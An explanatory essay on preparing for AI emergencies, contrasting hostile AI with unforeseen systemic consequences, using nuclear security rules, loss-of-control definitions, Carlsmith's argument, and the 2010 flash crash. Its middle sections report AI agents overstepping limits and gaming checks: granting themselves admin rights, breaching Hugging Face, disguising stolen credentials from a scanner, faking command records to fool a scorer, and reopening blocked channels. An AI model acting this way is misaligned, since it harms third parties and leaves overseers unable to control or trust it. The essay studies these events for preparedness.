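# Preparing for Hostile AI or for Unforeseen Systemic Consequences

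## The question and its terms

Preparedness for AI emergencies means building, in advance, the capacity to deal with a serious event that AI systems cause. Governments, AI laboratories and research institutes doing this work have to choose what kind of event to plan for. One kind is hostile AI, which is an AI system that pursues its own goal against human opposition and adapts to countermeasures, with or without malice. The other is an unforeseen systemic consequence, which is harm that arises from interactions among many AI systems, people and institutions. No one intends this harm or predicts its particular form.

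The choice matters because budgets are finite. An agency with a fixed sum for the next five years could spend it on specialists who can track a system that hides copies of itself, and on the legal authority to switch off data centres. Or it could spend the money on paper procedures in hospitals, spare capacity in payment networks, and staff who still know how to run a power grid by hand. Some purchases would help in either case, but many would not, so the agency cannot sensibly decide how much of anything to buy until it knows what it is preparing for.

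### Preparedness and prevention

Preparedness means the capacity, built before an event, to detect, limit, withstand and recover from it. Prevention means stopping the event from happening. The best-known forms of prevention for AI are alignment research, which is research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and proposals to pause or slow development.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, makes the same distinction and criticizes the literature for dealing almost entirely with prevention. He lists the steps for when an AI system is out of control: detection, verification, response and recovery, much the same sequence that computer-security teams follow after a break-in. To these he adds resilience, the capacity to absorb a shock and keep essential functions running, which must be built beforehand.

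Other writers use the word more broadly. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, a study of the US federal government, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) include efforts to predict and prevent emergencies as well as to detect them. Their recommendations range from hotlines and regular drills to protecting model weights, the files of learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Protecting weights shows why prevention is hard to separate from response. It is a preventive measure and does nothing once a thief has a copy, but it also helps a government that plans to respond by switching a model off, because that plan requires that no copies exist elsewhere.

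A workable way to sort such cases is to ask whether a measure would still have an effect after the event has begun. Gruetzemacher reasons this way when he proposes that large power stations keep a physical shutdown control that no cyberattack can bypass, since he assumes that an AI system has already escaped control. Without some such rule, a comparison of the two planning targets would be skewed, because all alignment research would count as preparation for hostile AI, even though that research aims to prevent the emergency from happening.

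Planners can't wait for certainty about either hostile AI or unforeseen systemic consequences. Wasil and colleagues point out that experts in counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning prepare without knowing the exact nature or timing of the threat. For Wasil and colleagues, a scenario only has to be plausible to be included.

### Planning targets

A planning target is the kind of event that planners prepare for and use to decide how extensive their measures should be. Most organisations leave theirs implicit, but American nuclear plants have had an explicit one since 1979. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls it the design basis threat, a general description of the attackers who might try to sabotage a plant or steal nuclear material, and whom the plant's defences must stop "with high assurance". The regulation, published in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal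 rules), requires operators to design their safeguards around these threats. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* describes the design basis threat as the most severe attack that a plant's security force must be able to repel.

The NRC follows intelligence on what potential adversaries can do and uses it to determine, in its words, "how much physical protection is enough". Each operator then designs a defence for its site that would defeat the attackers described, and the NRC reviews the resulting security plans. Without the description, no one could tell whether a plant had too few guards or too many.

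The description has changed with events. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress told the Commission to consider twelve factors, including suicide attacks, several coordinated teams, help from employees inside the plant, and threats by water and by air. The revised rule included suicide attackers, coordinated groups and cyber threats. World Nuclear News reported in *NRC updates terrorism regulations* that the rule covered attacks by land, water and the internet, but not by air. A planning target therefore also determines what a plan leaves out, and here the Commission decided to leave out air attacks, which Congress had told it to consider.

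The decision is also about money. NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposed rule that follows a presidential order to cut unnecessary burdens and respond to "credible risks", would loosen a range of security requirements. The Commission estimates net savings of between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate, and maintains that plants would remain adequately protected. The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an advocacy group that has long pressed for stronger plant security, disputes this in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026). It objects that security forces would no longer have to prevent some attacks that could release more radiation than the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and that operators could dismiss their armed guards and rely on the local police. The dispute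 is over how severe an attack a plant should pay to withstand. Planners for AI emergencies face the same question, but have no equivalent of the 1979 rule to start from.

### Loss of control, adversarial and accidental

The closest thing to a common description of an AI emergency is "loss of control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as a scenario in which one or more general-purpose AI systems (systems that can do many kinds of task, such as the models behind chatbots) operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control". The newer wording suits planners better because it includes events that people can recover from, though with terrible losses, and a response plan is useful only in those. Gruetzemacher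 builds on this point, arguing that where regaining control is impossible there is no response to plan, and the only useful work is to make recovery possible beforehand, even if it would still be "extremely costly".

Other definitions are in use, and the differences affect what a plan would cover. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". That wording could cover a single model that its operators cannot shut down for an afternoon, which would be far too minor to meet the 2026 report's definition. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), a RAND study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues, describes human oversight failing to constrain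 an autonomous system, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), by Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, surveyed the definitions and concluded that they vary too much for a common one to emerge. Of these definitions, the 2026 report's requires the most severe harm, so it is the most useful for deciding which emergencies deserve their own plan.

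Gruetzemacher adopts it and then divides the recoverable events in two. In adversarial loss of control, an advanced AI system intentionally seeks to undermine human control. In accidental loss of control, systemic or structural factors bring the loss about, and he gives several examples:

- People depend on AI systems for so long that they lose the skills to manage without them, or can no longer agree to switch them off.
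- Many AI systems interact faster than anyone can supervise, so that no one can step in when something fails.
- Systems fall into an unplanned, automated competition for resources and drain an energy supply or a financial market before people can react.

He separates them because an intelligent adversary adapts to the response and works against it, whereas a runaway interaction stops when someone breaks the links between the systems. He therefore pairs adversarial events with planned steps of increasing severity, and accidental ones with automatic circuit breakers.

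"Accidental" is a slightly misleading word for this, because the developers may not have intended the adversarial case either. A system can acquire goals in training that no one meant it to have. The distinction is whether a system is working against control, regardless of what its developers intended.

Gruetzemacher admits that the categories overlap. In one of his accidental scenarios, AI systems are embedded so deeply in infrastructure that their combined behaviour resembles an attack, though none of them has a strategy. He also concedes that recognising which type of event is under way is very important in practice, and that his framework does not explain how to do it. This is a serious gap because the framework prescribes different responses to events that could look alike in the first hours.

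His two categories correspond closely, though not exactly, to the two planning targets. Adversarial loss of control is hostile AI that has escaped human control. Accidental loss of control is narrower than unforeseen systemic consequences, because a group of AI systems can do great harm together while each remains under its owner's control. An event on a list of scenarios is partly foreseen, but its particular form remains unforeseen. For example, a planner may expect that automated traders could one day crash a market, but not know which market, how, or when.

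Other work makes the same split. The 2025 report distinguished "active" loss of control, in which AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, from "passive" loss, in which people hand over important decisions to systems too fast, complex or opaque to oversee. The 2026 report keeps the distinction but limits its loss-of-control section to the active kind and discusses scenarios like the passive kind partly under human autonomy. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) also restates both categories, then excludes systems that are unpredictable but do not seek power. Gruetzemacher is unusual in using one definition to cover both sides of the split and asking what a plan for each would contain.

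### Tractability

Tractability is how much a given amount of effort would improve the outcome. It differs from how likely an event is and from how severe it would be, and people often run the three together. Let *p* be the probability of an event, *S* the harm it would do if no one had prepared, and *r* the share of that harm that a given budget would avert. The expected benefit of spending the budget on that event is then

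*p* × *S* × *r*,

and tractability is *r*.

Two risks with the same expected damage can differ in whether preparing for them is worth the money. Suppose, with invented figures, that one event has a 1% chance of happening and would do $10 trillion of damage, while another has a 10% chance and would do $1 trillion. The expected damage is $100 billion in each case. If $1 billion of preparation would avert 0.5% of the damage in the first case and 5% in the second, its expected benefit is $500 million in the first, which is less than it cost, and $5 billion in the second.

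The right budget depends on more than tractability. According to the 2026 report, some experts consider human extinction a plausible outcome of loss of control, while others think such catastrophes are implausible. Someone in the first group could reasonably spend on a target where effort achieves little, because *S* is so large. Returns also diminish, so it may be best to split the budget, spending each further sum where it averts the most expected harm. Preparation may also change *p*. Gruetzemacher argues that visible preparation could deter an AI system from attempting a takeover, which would lower the probability of a hostile event as well as its harm. His argument rests on how a calculating system ought to reason, not on any observed case, and he accepts that it does not apply to accidental events.

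He also calls resilience "politically tractable and immediately actionable", by which he mainly means that it requires neither a slowdown in AI development nor a solution to alignment. Ease of adoption is only part of tractability, because a measure that every legislature would pass still has a low *r* if it averts almost no harm.

No one can measure *r* for an event that has never happened, but planners can estimate it indirectly by asking five questions about each target.

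1. Can they specify the event? The design basis threat works because an engineer can take a description of the attackers and calculate what would stop them. A target too vague to rule any purchase in or out gives an agency no help with its budget.
2. Does the event give warning, early enough to act on and in a form that someone would recognise? Somani and colleagues found no clear consensus on the best warning signs of a loss of control. They add that detection currently leans on developers' own monitoring and on tests before release, though models may behave differently under test.
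3. Do measures exist? A measure counts if someone could put it in place now and there is some reason, beyond its being on a list of proposals, to think it would work on this kind of event.
4. Who has the authority to act, and at what cost? Switching off a data centre harms everyone who relies on it, and a plan is worth little if the person entitled to give the order would not dare to. Somani and colleagues report that no clear threshold exists at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Gruetzemacher expects the political cost to differ sharply between the two targets: low for circuit breakers, high for escalating measures, which he thinks would need authorisation at the level of national security.
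5. Can anyone test the plan before it is needed? Nuclear plants must undergo "force-on-force" exercises, mock attacks that try a plant's entire security at once. They remain compulsory under NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026), which roughly halves the resources that go into security inspections. Wasil and colleagues want regular drills for AI emergencies for much the same reason, so that officials discover the faults in a plan during an exercise and can correct them.

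## What makes an AI system hostile

In emergency planning, an AI system is called hostile if it pursues an end of its own, does so against opposition, and adapts to countermeasures. A system must meet all three conditions. The term describes the system's behaviour and does not imply that it has feelings.

An end is an outcome that a system keeps working towards by different means. Suppose a program fails to fetch a file. If it only repeats the same request, getting the file is not its end. If it tries another server, then searches for a password, then requests a copy from another program, getting the file is its end. An observer can see this without knowing whether the program experiences anything. The end is the system's own if the people responsible for the system did not ask for it and would stop it if they understood what the system was doing. This excludes a chess program that adapts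 to every move in order to win, because its owner wants it to win. It includes intermediate ends. If a company asks an AI system for a market report and the system breaks into a competitor's database to write it, the break-in is the system's own end even though the company asked for the report.

Opposition can come from a person trying to stop the system or from a barrier set up beforehand, such as a firewall or a rule in the system's instructions. A system that stops pursuing its goal when told to may be a nuisance, but it doesn't require an emergency plan.

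Many older hazards do not count as hostile AI because they cannot adapt. A simple computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, spreads against its victims' wishes, but it can use only the methods its writer gave it. A repair that blocks those methods stops the worm, whereas a hostile AI system would look for another method.

### Why hostility needs no malice

The best-known account of how a system could come to work against people without disliking them rests on two theses that Bostrom named and defended in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). One of them, the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. If the thesis is right, a very capable system could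 have calculating digits of pi as its only goal. People tend to expect an intelligent machine to share some human concerns, but they base that expectation on the intelligent beings they know, who are all human.

The instrumental convergence thesis is the claim that agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones, because some things are useful for almost any purpose. Bostrom's examples include staying in operation, keeping the final goal unchanged and acquiring resources. A system whose final goal is to calculate digits of pi will produce more of them if it has more computers, and no more if someone switches it off. It therefore has a reason to take over computers and prevent a shutdown, which brings it into conflict with the people who own the computers and control the switch.

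Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, built a full argument for catastrophe on this idea and put a probability on each step. He tries not to rely on the older assumption that an AI system would maximize a single mathematical function. His argument concerns systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as research, strategy and persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what power over people and resources would let them do. Each of his estimates assumes that the steps before it have happened, and they cover the period to 2070:

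1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable (65%).
2. People have strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build systems that do not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of the systems in use do seek power in this way, and cause more than about $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers humanity (40%).
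6. This amounts to an existential catastrophe (95%).

These multiply to about 5%, and Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. For emergency planning, the fourth step is more important than the last. On the original figures, the chance of reaching the fourth step is about 13.5%. In 60% of those cases, or about 8% overall, AI systems do enormous damage by seeking power but people never permanently lose control. Preparedness would help most in those cases, which are more likely on the original figures than a permanent loss of control.

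*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) compares its own claims with Carlsmith's premises and lists a further precondition, situational awareness, meaning that some systems will know what they are and be able to tell training from real use. A hostile system with this awareness would be harder to detect because it could behave well in training and differently afterwards.

### Objections to the argument

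Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that the standard argument for existential risk from AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. As they reconstruct it, the argument has two premises: AI may become superintelligent, at which point humans lose control of it, and any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They find that the first premise requires general intelligence, which in humans includes the ability to ask whether a goal is worth pursuing, while the second requires only instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve a given goal. If the premises use different senses, the conclusion does not follow. If they use the same sense, Müller and Cannon argue that at least one premise is false, because a system that can reflect on its goals could not have just any goal, and one that cannot would not be intelligent enough to escape human control.

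One objection is that a system intelligent enough to escape human control would also be able to reflect on its goals and reject a bad one. One reply is that escaping control takes only instrumental skills. A system would have to plan, persuade and break into computers better than the people guarding it, and it could use those skills to pursue a goal that no thoughtful person would endorse. Another reply is that even a system able to reflect may have no standard for rejecting its goal. People reconsider a goal by weighing it against other things they care about, but a system with one final goal has nothing else to weigh it against, and giving the goal up would count as a failure by the only measure it has. Defenders of the objection can answer that a mind so narrow would be unlikely to outwit humanity. No superintelligent system exists to examine, so the disagreement remains open.

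Müller and Cannon concede that merely instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly, but they dispute the inference from such AI to superintelligence and extinction. Emergency planners do not have to resolve this dispute, because a system can defeat a hospital's or a power company's defences long before it could defeat everyone's.

The other main objection is that the orthogonality thesis is about what is possible, while planners need to know what is likely. Developers do not choose goals at random from all possible goals. They train systems on human writing and reward them for being helpful, which could make hostile goals rare. The objection is correct. The thesis rules out the idea that intelligence guarantees good behaviour, but it cannot establish how often training goes wrong, which requires evidence from real systems.

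### Misuse, malfunction and bad instructions

AI systems can cause serious harm without being hostile, and the right response depends on which kind of event is under way.

In human misuse, the goal is a person's rather than the AI system's. A criminal who uses an AI system to break into a bank may attack as quickly and adaptively as a hostile system would. Unlike with a hostile system, however, investigators can look for the criminal, and the threat of punishment may deter others. Switching off the system may also achieve little if the criminal can rent another.

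A malfunctioning system does not cause damage in pursuit of a goal. It may repeat an error quickly, but it does not adapt to people's attempts to correct it, so fixing the fault ends the incident.

A badly specified instruction is the hardest case to distinguish from hostility. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, gives an example in a technical report of August 2026. During training, the company told an AI agent (a model that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser) to publish a post with a particular update time on a practice social media site. The site had no way to set this time, so the agent explored the computer it was running on, gave itself full administrative rights and changed the time directly. It followed the instruction by a method the developers had not intended, and the training process rewarded it.

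Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the task as its designers intended. This case alone is not hostility, because no one had told the agent to leave the computer's permissions alone or was trying to stop it. Better-worded instructions might have prevented it. It becomes hostility when people forbid or block the method and the system works around them. The training may have made that more likely by reinforcing the behaviour. OpenAI found that this kind of out-of-bounds probing became more frequent during one training run.

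### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of the tasks OpenAI had assigned. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives a more detailed account of their behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and transcripts.

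The test, ExploitGym, measures skill at attacking software. Each agent received a program with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". The instructions ruled out any other approach. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible because the flaw could not be exploited. In OpenAI's own evaluations, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model.

OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep each one isolated. But the agents all downloaded software through the same internal service, and those with impossible tasks discovered that they could leave messages for one another there. Between July 8 and July 13, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The attackers exploited previously unknown software flaws and used login credentials they had found exposed on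 the internet. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator-level access across several clusters.

Within hours of setting up their message board, agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, and METR concludes that they could have earned a perfect score by submitting it. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check whether they had used the permitted flaw. Most of their later effort, including the attack, went into finding ways to fool this check, which OpenAI had not set up.

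*Deviant Machines* (2026) notes that accounts of the motive differ. Hugging Face inferred from its investigation that the agents had come for the answers to their tasks. METR used AI systems to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It found that about 60% mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, and about 30% mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. METR did not have time to check these classifications closely, and it warns that the two motives were often hard to tell apart. It also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the breach, to read the transcripts. The exact split is uncertain, but the agents were trying to cheat under either motive.

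### Whether the breach was hostile

The agents had a goal that their operators did not want. OpenAI had asked them to exploit a particular flaw, but they tried to get a passing score without doing so. In the transcripts, one agent wrote in its reasoning, the text that a model produces before it acts, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Many others also acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. The transcripts contradict an early report by Fortune (2026), which suggested that the AI did not know it was hacking. The report also repeated OpenAI's statement that the models had no malicious intent, which may well be right.

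Some agents also asked whether it was ethical, which bears a little on Müller and Cannon's objection. METR found one agent that refused to take part and another that vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data. The ethical remarks mostly changed nothing, and no agent tried to alert a human. This does not refute Müller and Cannon, since a line of text about ethics is far less than the reflection they have in mind, but it does show that a system can question whether an action is ethical and still go ahead with it.

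The agents also acted against opposition, mainly the automated controls at both companies. When a scanner rejected files that contained a stolen credential, one agent planned to disguise the credential. METR found faked records in about 7% of the transcripts, in which an agent appeared to run one command while actually running another. These records were small tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the scorer. METR saw little reasoning about deceiving people, but people investigating the incident had to rely on the same transcripts.

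The evidence on adaptation is more mixed. Agents had been leaving each other messages on the download service since May, and by early July their traffic had overloaded it. On July 5 and 6 OpenAI rebuilt the service, erased the messages, withdrew a shared credential and blocked the vulnerable routes. OpenAI resumed testing on July 7, and by July 8 agents had found another way to leave messages.

This was probably not a deliberate response to the repairs, although it looks like one. The agent that started the main new board found the method while looking for a way to cheat, and according to METR it did not know that other agents had already set up a smaller board that day. OpenAI says that its research model, which drove most of the breach, had been in training while the earlier board was active, and that training had reinforced unauthorised collaboration. Most likely, thousands of capable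 agents were searching the same environment for any opening, so after one was closed they found another.

Other episodes are clearer. When agents could not reach Hugging Face directly from OpenAI's network, they sent their requests through a third party's server that they had already broken into. On July 19, agents running a different internal model found key material left over from the earlier activity and used it to regain administrator access to the download service. But when Hugging Face revoked the stolen credentials on July 13, some of the remaining agents simply noted that they had lost access and waited for it to return.

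The breach also gives mixed support to instrumental convergence. METR's classifier tagged 66 of the 100 agents as interested in obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials in general, which fits the prediction that agents will gather resources whatever their particular goal. The prediction that agents will preserve themselves fits less well, since agents repeatedly volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own run or ruin their own score, because the results would help the others. A theory about individual agents would not have predicted this, although it could be interpreted as agents preserving the group's goal instead of their own chances.

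### The part the group played

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) quotes OpenAI's description of the attack as "dangerous actions that no human directed", which rules out misuse. The description doesn't establish how much of the harm came from the agents' individual goals and how much from their effect on one another.

Being in a group clearly affected what the agents did. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined it. One explained, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The agents assigned each other work, specialised and pooled their discoveries. METR judges that they reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time.

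Later experiments reproduced parts of this. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), agents that could not finish a task asked for help on a channel that no one had assigned to them. In one variant, none of 70 agents did so, which suggests that the behaviour depends heavily on the surroundings. When *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) added a sentence to the agents' instructions saying that they had been trained to collaborate when this was helpful, they contacted each other much more often. The paper calls this crude evidence that training for teamwork could increase unwanted coordination. Nearly all the agents in the same reproduction tried to cheat, so cheating and coordination look separable. Individual agents tended to cheat, and contact with others increased the scale of the cheating.

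The breach was therefore both hostile and a group effect. This matters because Gruetzemacher assigns different responses to adversarial and accidental loss of control. The attack faded partly as a runaway interaction would. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped running at once, for reasons METR could not establish. By then, all eleven agents that METR ranked as the main coordinators were gone, and activity dropped sharply. Cutting the links between agents would probably have helped at any stage, but a planner who expected only a runaway interaction would not have anticipated disguised credentials or faked records.

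OpenAI describes the breach as an outlier that required impossible tasks, unusually persistent models and messages between agents. It also reports that, in its own preliminary experiments, the models were more than a hundred times less likely to compromise outside systems when they ran with the instructions and software that its customers get. If that result holds up, whether a model is hostile depends partly on the setting it runs in. That would help with prevention, but people preparing for an emergency still have to assume that a model will one day run in the wrong setting.

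### What a planner needs from the definition

People responding to an event like this will not know the motive. METR's investigators had over a thousand unredacted transcripts, most with only small gaps, and still could not always tell whether an agent wanted the answers or the scorer's code. A hospital or a network operator would have no such material in the first hours. Its decisions would depend on whether a measure taken in the morning would still work that night, not on the motive.

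For planning purposes, hostile AI is behaviour that defeats a fixed defence, whatever its cause. A fixed defence, such as a list of blocked addresses or a single repaired flaw, stays the same while the other side keeps trying. It can be enough against a malfunction, but it only delays a system that keeps searching for a way through, whether the search comes from a goal acquired in training, a badly designed test or hundreds of agents encouraging one another. Changing the defence and watching what happens can help responders tell which they face. If the harm returns by a new route, they should plan for an opponent, although a failure spreading through a tightly connected network can also appear in new places without any system searching for them.

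OpenAI unintentionally ran a test of this kind when it repaired its download service on July 5 and 6. The agents had a new channel by July 8, and OpenAI did not detect the renewed activity until July 19.

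## What makes a consequence systemic and unforeseen

Unforeseen systemic consequences, the alternative to hostile AI as a planning target, are harms that spread without any system working to spread them. For example, when a bank fails, the banks that lent to it may fail too, and when one power line shuts down, the next may overload.

Being systemic and being unforeseen are separate properties. Rush-hour traffic is systemic because thousands of drivers cause it together, but everybody foresees it. A drug's rare side effect can surprise everybody and harm only one patient. Planners do not know what to buy for an event they have not foreseen, and when an event is systemic, there may be no single person or machine to stop.

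### Degrees of unforeseeability

In *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), the sociologist Robert Merton gave five reasons why people's actions have results they did not expect:

- They do not know enough to predict the results.
- They make mistakes, often by assuming that what worked before will work again.
- They want the immediate result so badly that they do not consider any other. Merton calls this the "imperious immediacy of interest".
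- Their values commit them to an action whatever follows from it.
- They hear a prediction and change their behaviour because of it, so that it does not come true.

Of these, only a lack of knowledge can make an event impossible to foresee. Someone who thought only of the immediate result could have foreseen the rest by thinking more carefully. "Unforeseen" therefore covers at least three situations.

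People often foresee the kind of event that will happen but not its details. An electricity company knows that storms will bring down some of its lines, but not which ones. The Hugging Face breach was partly like this. Bostrom had argued in 2012 that AI systems would tend to acquire resources whatever their goals, but OpenAI did not expect its agents to turn a software download service into a message board.

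Other events are foreseeable, but people ignore the risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, describe a fatal crash of one of Uber's self-driving cars in early 2018. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that oversensitive braking would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project. They could already foresee that a car without its emergency brake might fail to stop.

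There are also events that no one could have named beforehand. When manufacturers introduced chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as refrigerants around 1930, the gases seemed unusually safe because they were neither poisonous nor flammable. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland did not work out until 1974 that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere, break down there and destroy ozone. In 1930 no one knew the chemistry a planner would have needed to list ozone loss as a danger.

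These situations also differ in whether anyone can calculate a probability. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for chances that people can measure and "uncertainty" for those they cannot. For example, a champagne maker who knows roughly what proportion of the bottles will burst can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. When an event is uncertain, nobody can check the value of *p* in *p* × *S* × *r*. Two careful planners' estimates could differ by a factor of a hundred, and no record would show which was right. Hostile AI has this problem too. Carlsmith roughly doubled his estimate of the probability of a catastrophe from power-seeking AI, though none had occurred to learn from.

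### Planning for an event no one can name

Planners can prepare for the effects of an event that no one can foresee, because many different causes have the same effects. A hospital might lose power because of a storm, a cyberattack, a software fault, or a group of AI systems that together draw more electricity than the grid can supply. It needs a generator in all of these cases, and in cases nobody has thought of.

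Suppose that each of 50 independent causes has a 1% chance of blacking out a region in the next ten years, and that planners can name only 10 of them. The chance that at least one of the named causes occurs is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%. For all 50 causes, it is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%. Plans that deal only with the named causes would miss most of the danger, but a plan for blackouts would be useful whichever cause occurred. Planners might also be able to estimate the overall chance from the record of past blackouts, without knowing the causes. Knight similarly argued that people can reduce uncertainty by grouping cases.

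The same reasoning applies to CFCs. No one in 1930 could have prepared for ozone loss, but a chemist could have asked where a gas that hardly breaks down would end up, and measured how much was collecting there.

Preparing for a class of effects without knowing their cause has limits. The class must be narrow enough that people know what to buy, such as "a regional blackout lasting more than three days" rather than "harm to society." A new cause can also produce a familiar effect on an unfamiliar scale, or disable the backup along with the main system. A generator with three days of fuel is little help in a blackout that lasts a month and stops fuel deliveries.

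### What EU law means by "systemic risk"

Engineers and economists usually call a risk systemic when a failure in one part of a system can spread to the rest. In the European Union's AI Act of 2024, the term instead means a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose AI models. Such a risk has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable" harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

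The EU's code of practice for these models specifies four such risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. A single model that its operators cannot shut down can therefore be a systemic risk in EU law, even if it never interacts with another AI system. A market crash caused jointly by thousands of small, specialised trading programs would not count as a systemic risk, because none of the programs is a general-purpose model. So a company's plan for "systemic risk" under the code may be mainly a plan for hostile AI or misuse.

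### Why some systems produce accidents

The best-known theory of how ordinary faults combine into disasters comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who developed it in *Normal Accidents* (1984) after studying the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. On March 28, 1979, the pumps feeding water to the plant's steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but workers had left the valves on their pipes closed after maintenance. Pressure in the reactor rose and opened a relief valve, which then stuck open. A control room light indicated that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. A gauge misled the operators into thinking the reactor had too much water, so they reduced the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

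None of these faults was remarkable. Perrow attributes the accident to two properties of the plant:

- Interactive complexity means that parts of a system affect one another in ways that its designers did not plan and its operators cannot easily see. At Three Mile Island, a valve, a light and a gauge together gave the operators a false picture of the reactor.
- Tight coupling means that the parts have so little slack between them that a failure in one spreads before anyone can step in. Steps must follow in a fixed order, delays are impossible, and people cannot improvise substitutes.

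A system can be complex or tightly coupled without being both. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department can wait until next week. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, so its engineers can understand how it might fail. Perrow argues that accidents are inevitable, though perhaps rare, in systems with both properties, which is why he calls such accidents "normal".

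He also argues that no one can manage such systems well. Because the systems are complex, operators on the spot need freedom to investigate and improvise, but tight coupling leaves no time for this, so they must strictly follow procedures set in advance. Safety devices help less than one might expect because each one adds a part that can interact with the rest.

Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini disputed this pessimism in *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991). They described aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres that had very few serious accidents despite being complex and tightly coupled. The crews followed a strict hierarchy in quiet periods but let the people with the most relevant skill take charge when work became hectic. This is good evidence that organisation can reduce accidents, but it is less reassuring about AI. Those crews practised constantly on equipment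 that changed slowly, while companies may replace an AI model within months and no one may know every system that depends on it.

### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

A systemic failure can be over before most people know it has begun. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructs a crash of this kind.

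Prices had been falling all day because of worries about European government debt. At 2:32 p.m. a large fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against further falls. The contracts, called E-Minis, follow the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The company's program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

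The buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and try not to hold much for long. At about 2:41 these programs began reselling the contracts, largely to one another. Trading volume stayed very high, and the fund company's program responded by selling faster. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, the high-frequency programs traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200. The price of E-Minis fell by more than 5% in under five minutes.

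At 2:45:28 the exchange's automatic safeguard paused trading in E-Minis for five seconds. Buyers returned and the price began to recover. The fund company's program kept selling until about 2:51 while prices rose, so its sales alone cannot explain the fall.

By then the trouble had spread to individual shares. Many trading firms had set their systems to stop when prices moved too sharply. As these firms withdrew, some orders met only placeholder offers that no one had expected to be used. A few shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their levels a few minutes earlier. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

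Both of Perrow's properties were present. The fund company's program treated high volume as a sign that there were plenty of buyers. That is usually reasonable, but this time much of the volume came from the same contracts changing hands repeatedly. No one watching a single program could have seen this. The coupling was tight because programs made thousands of trades in the time a person would need to understand one price chart.

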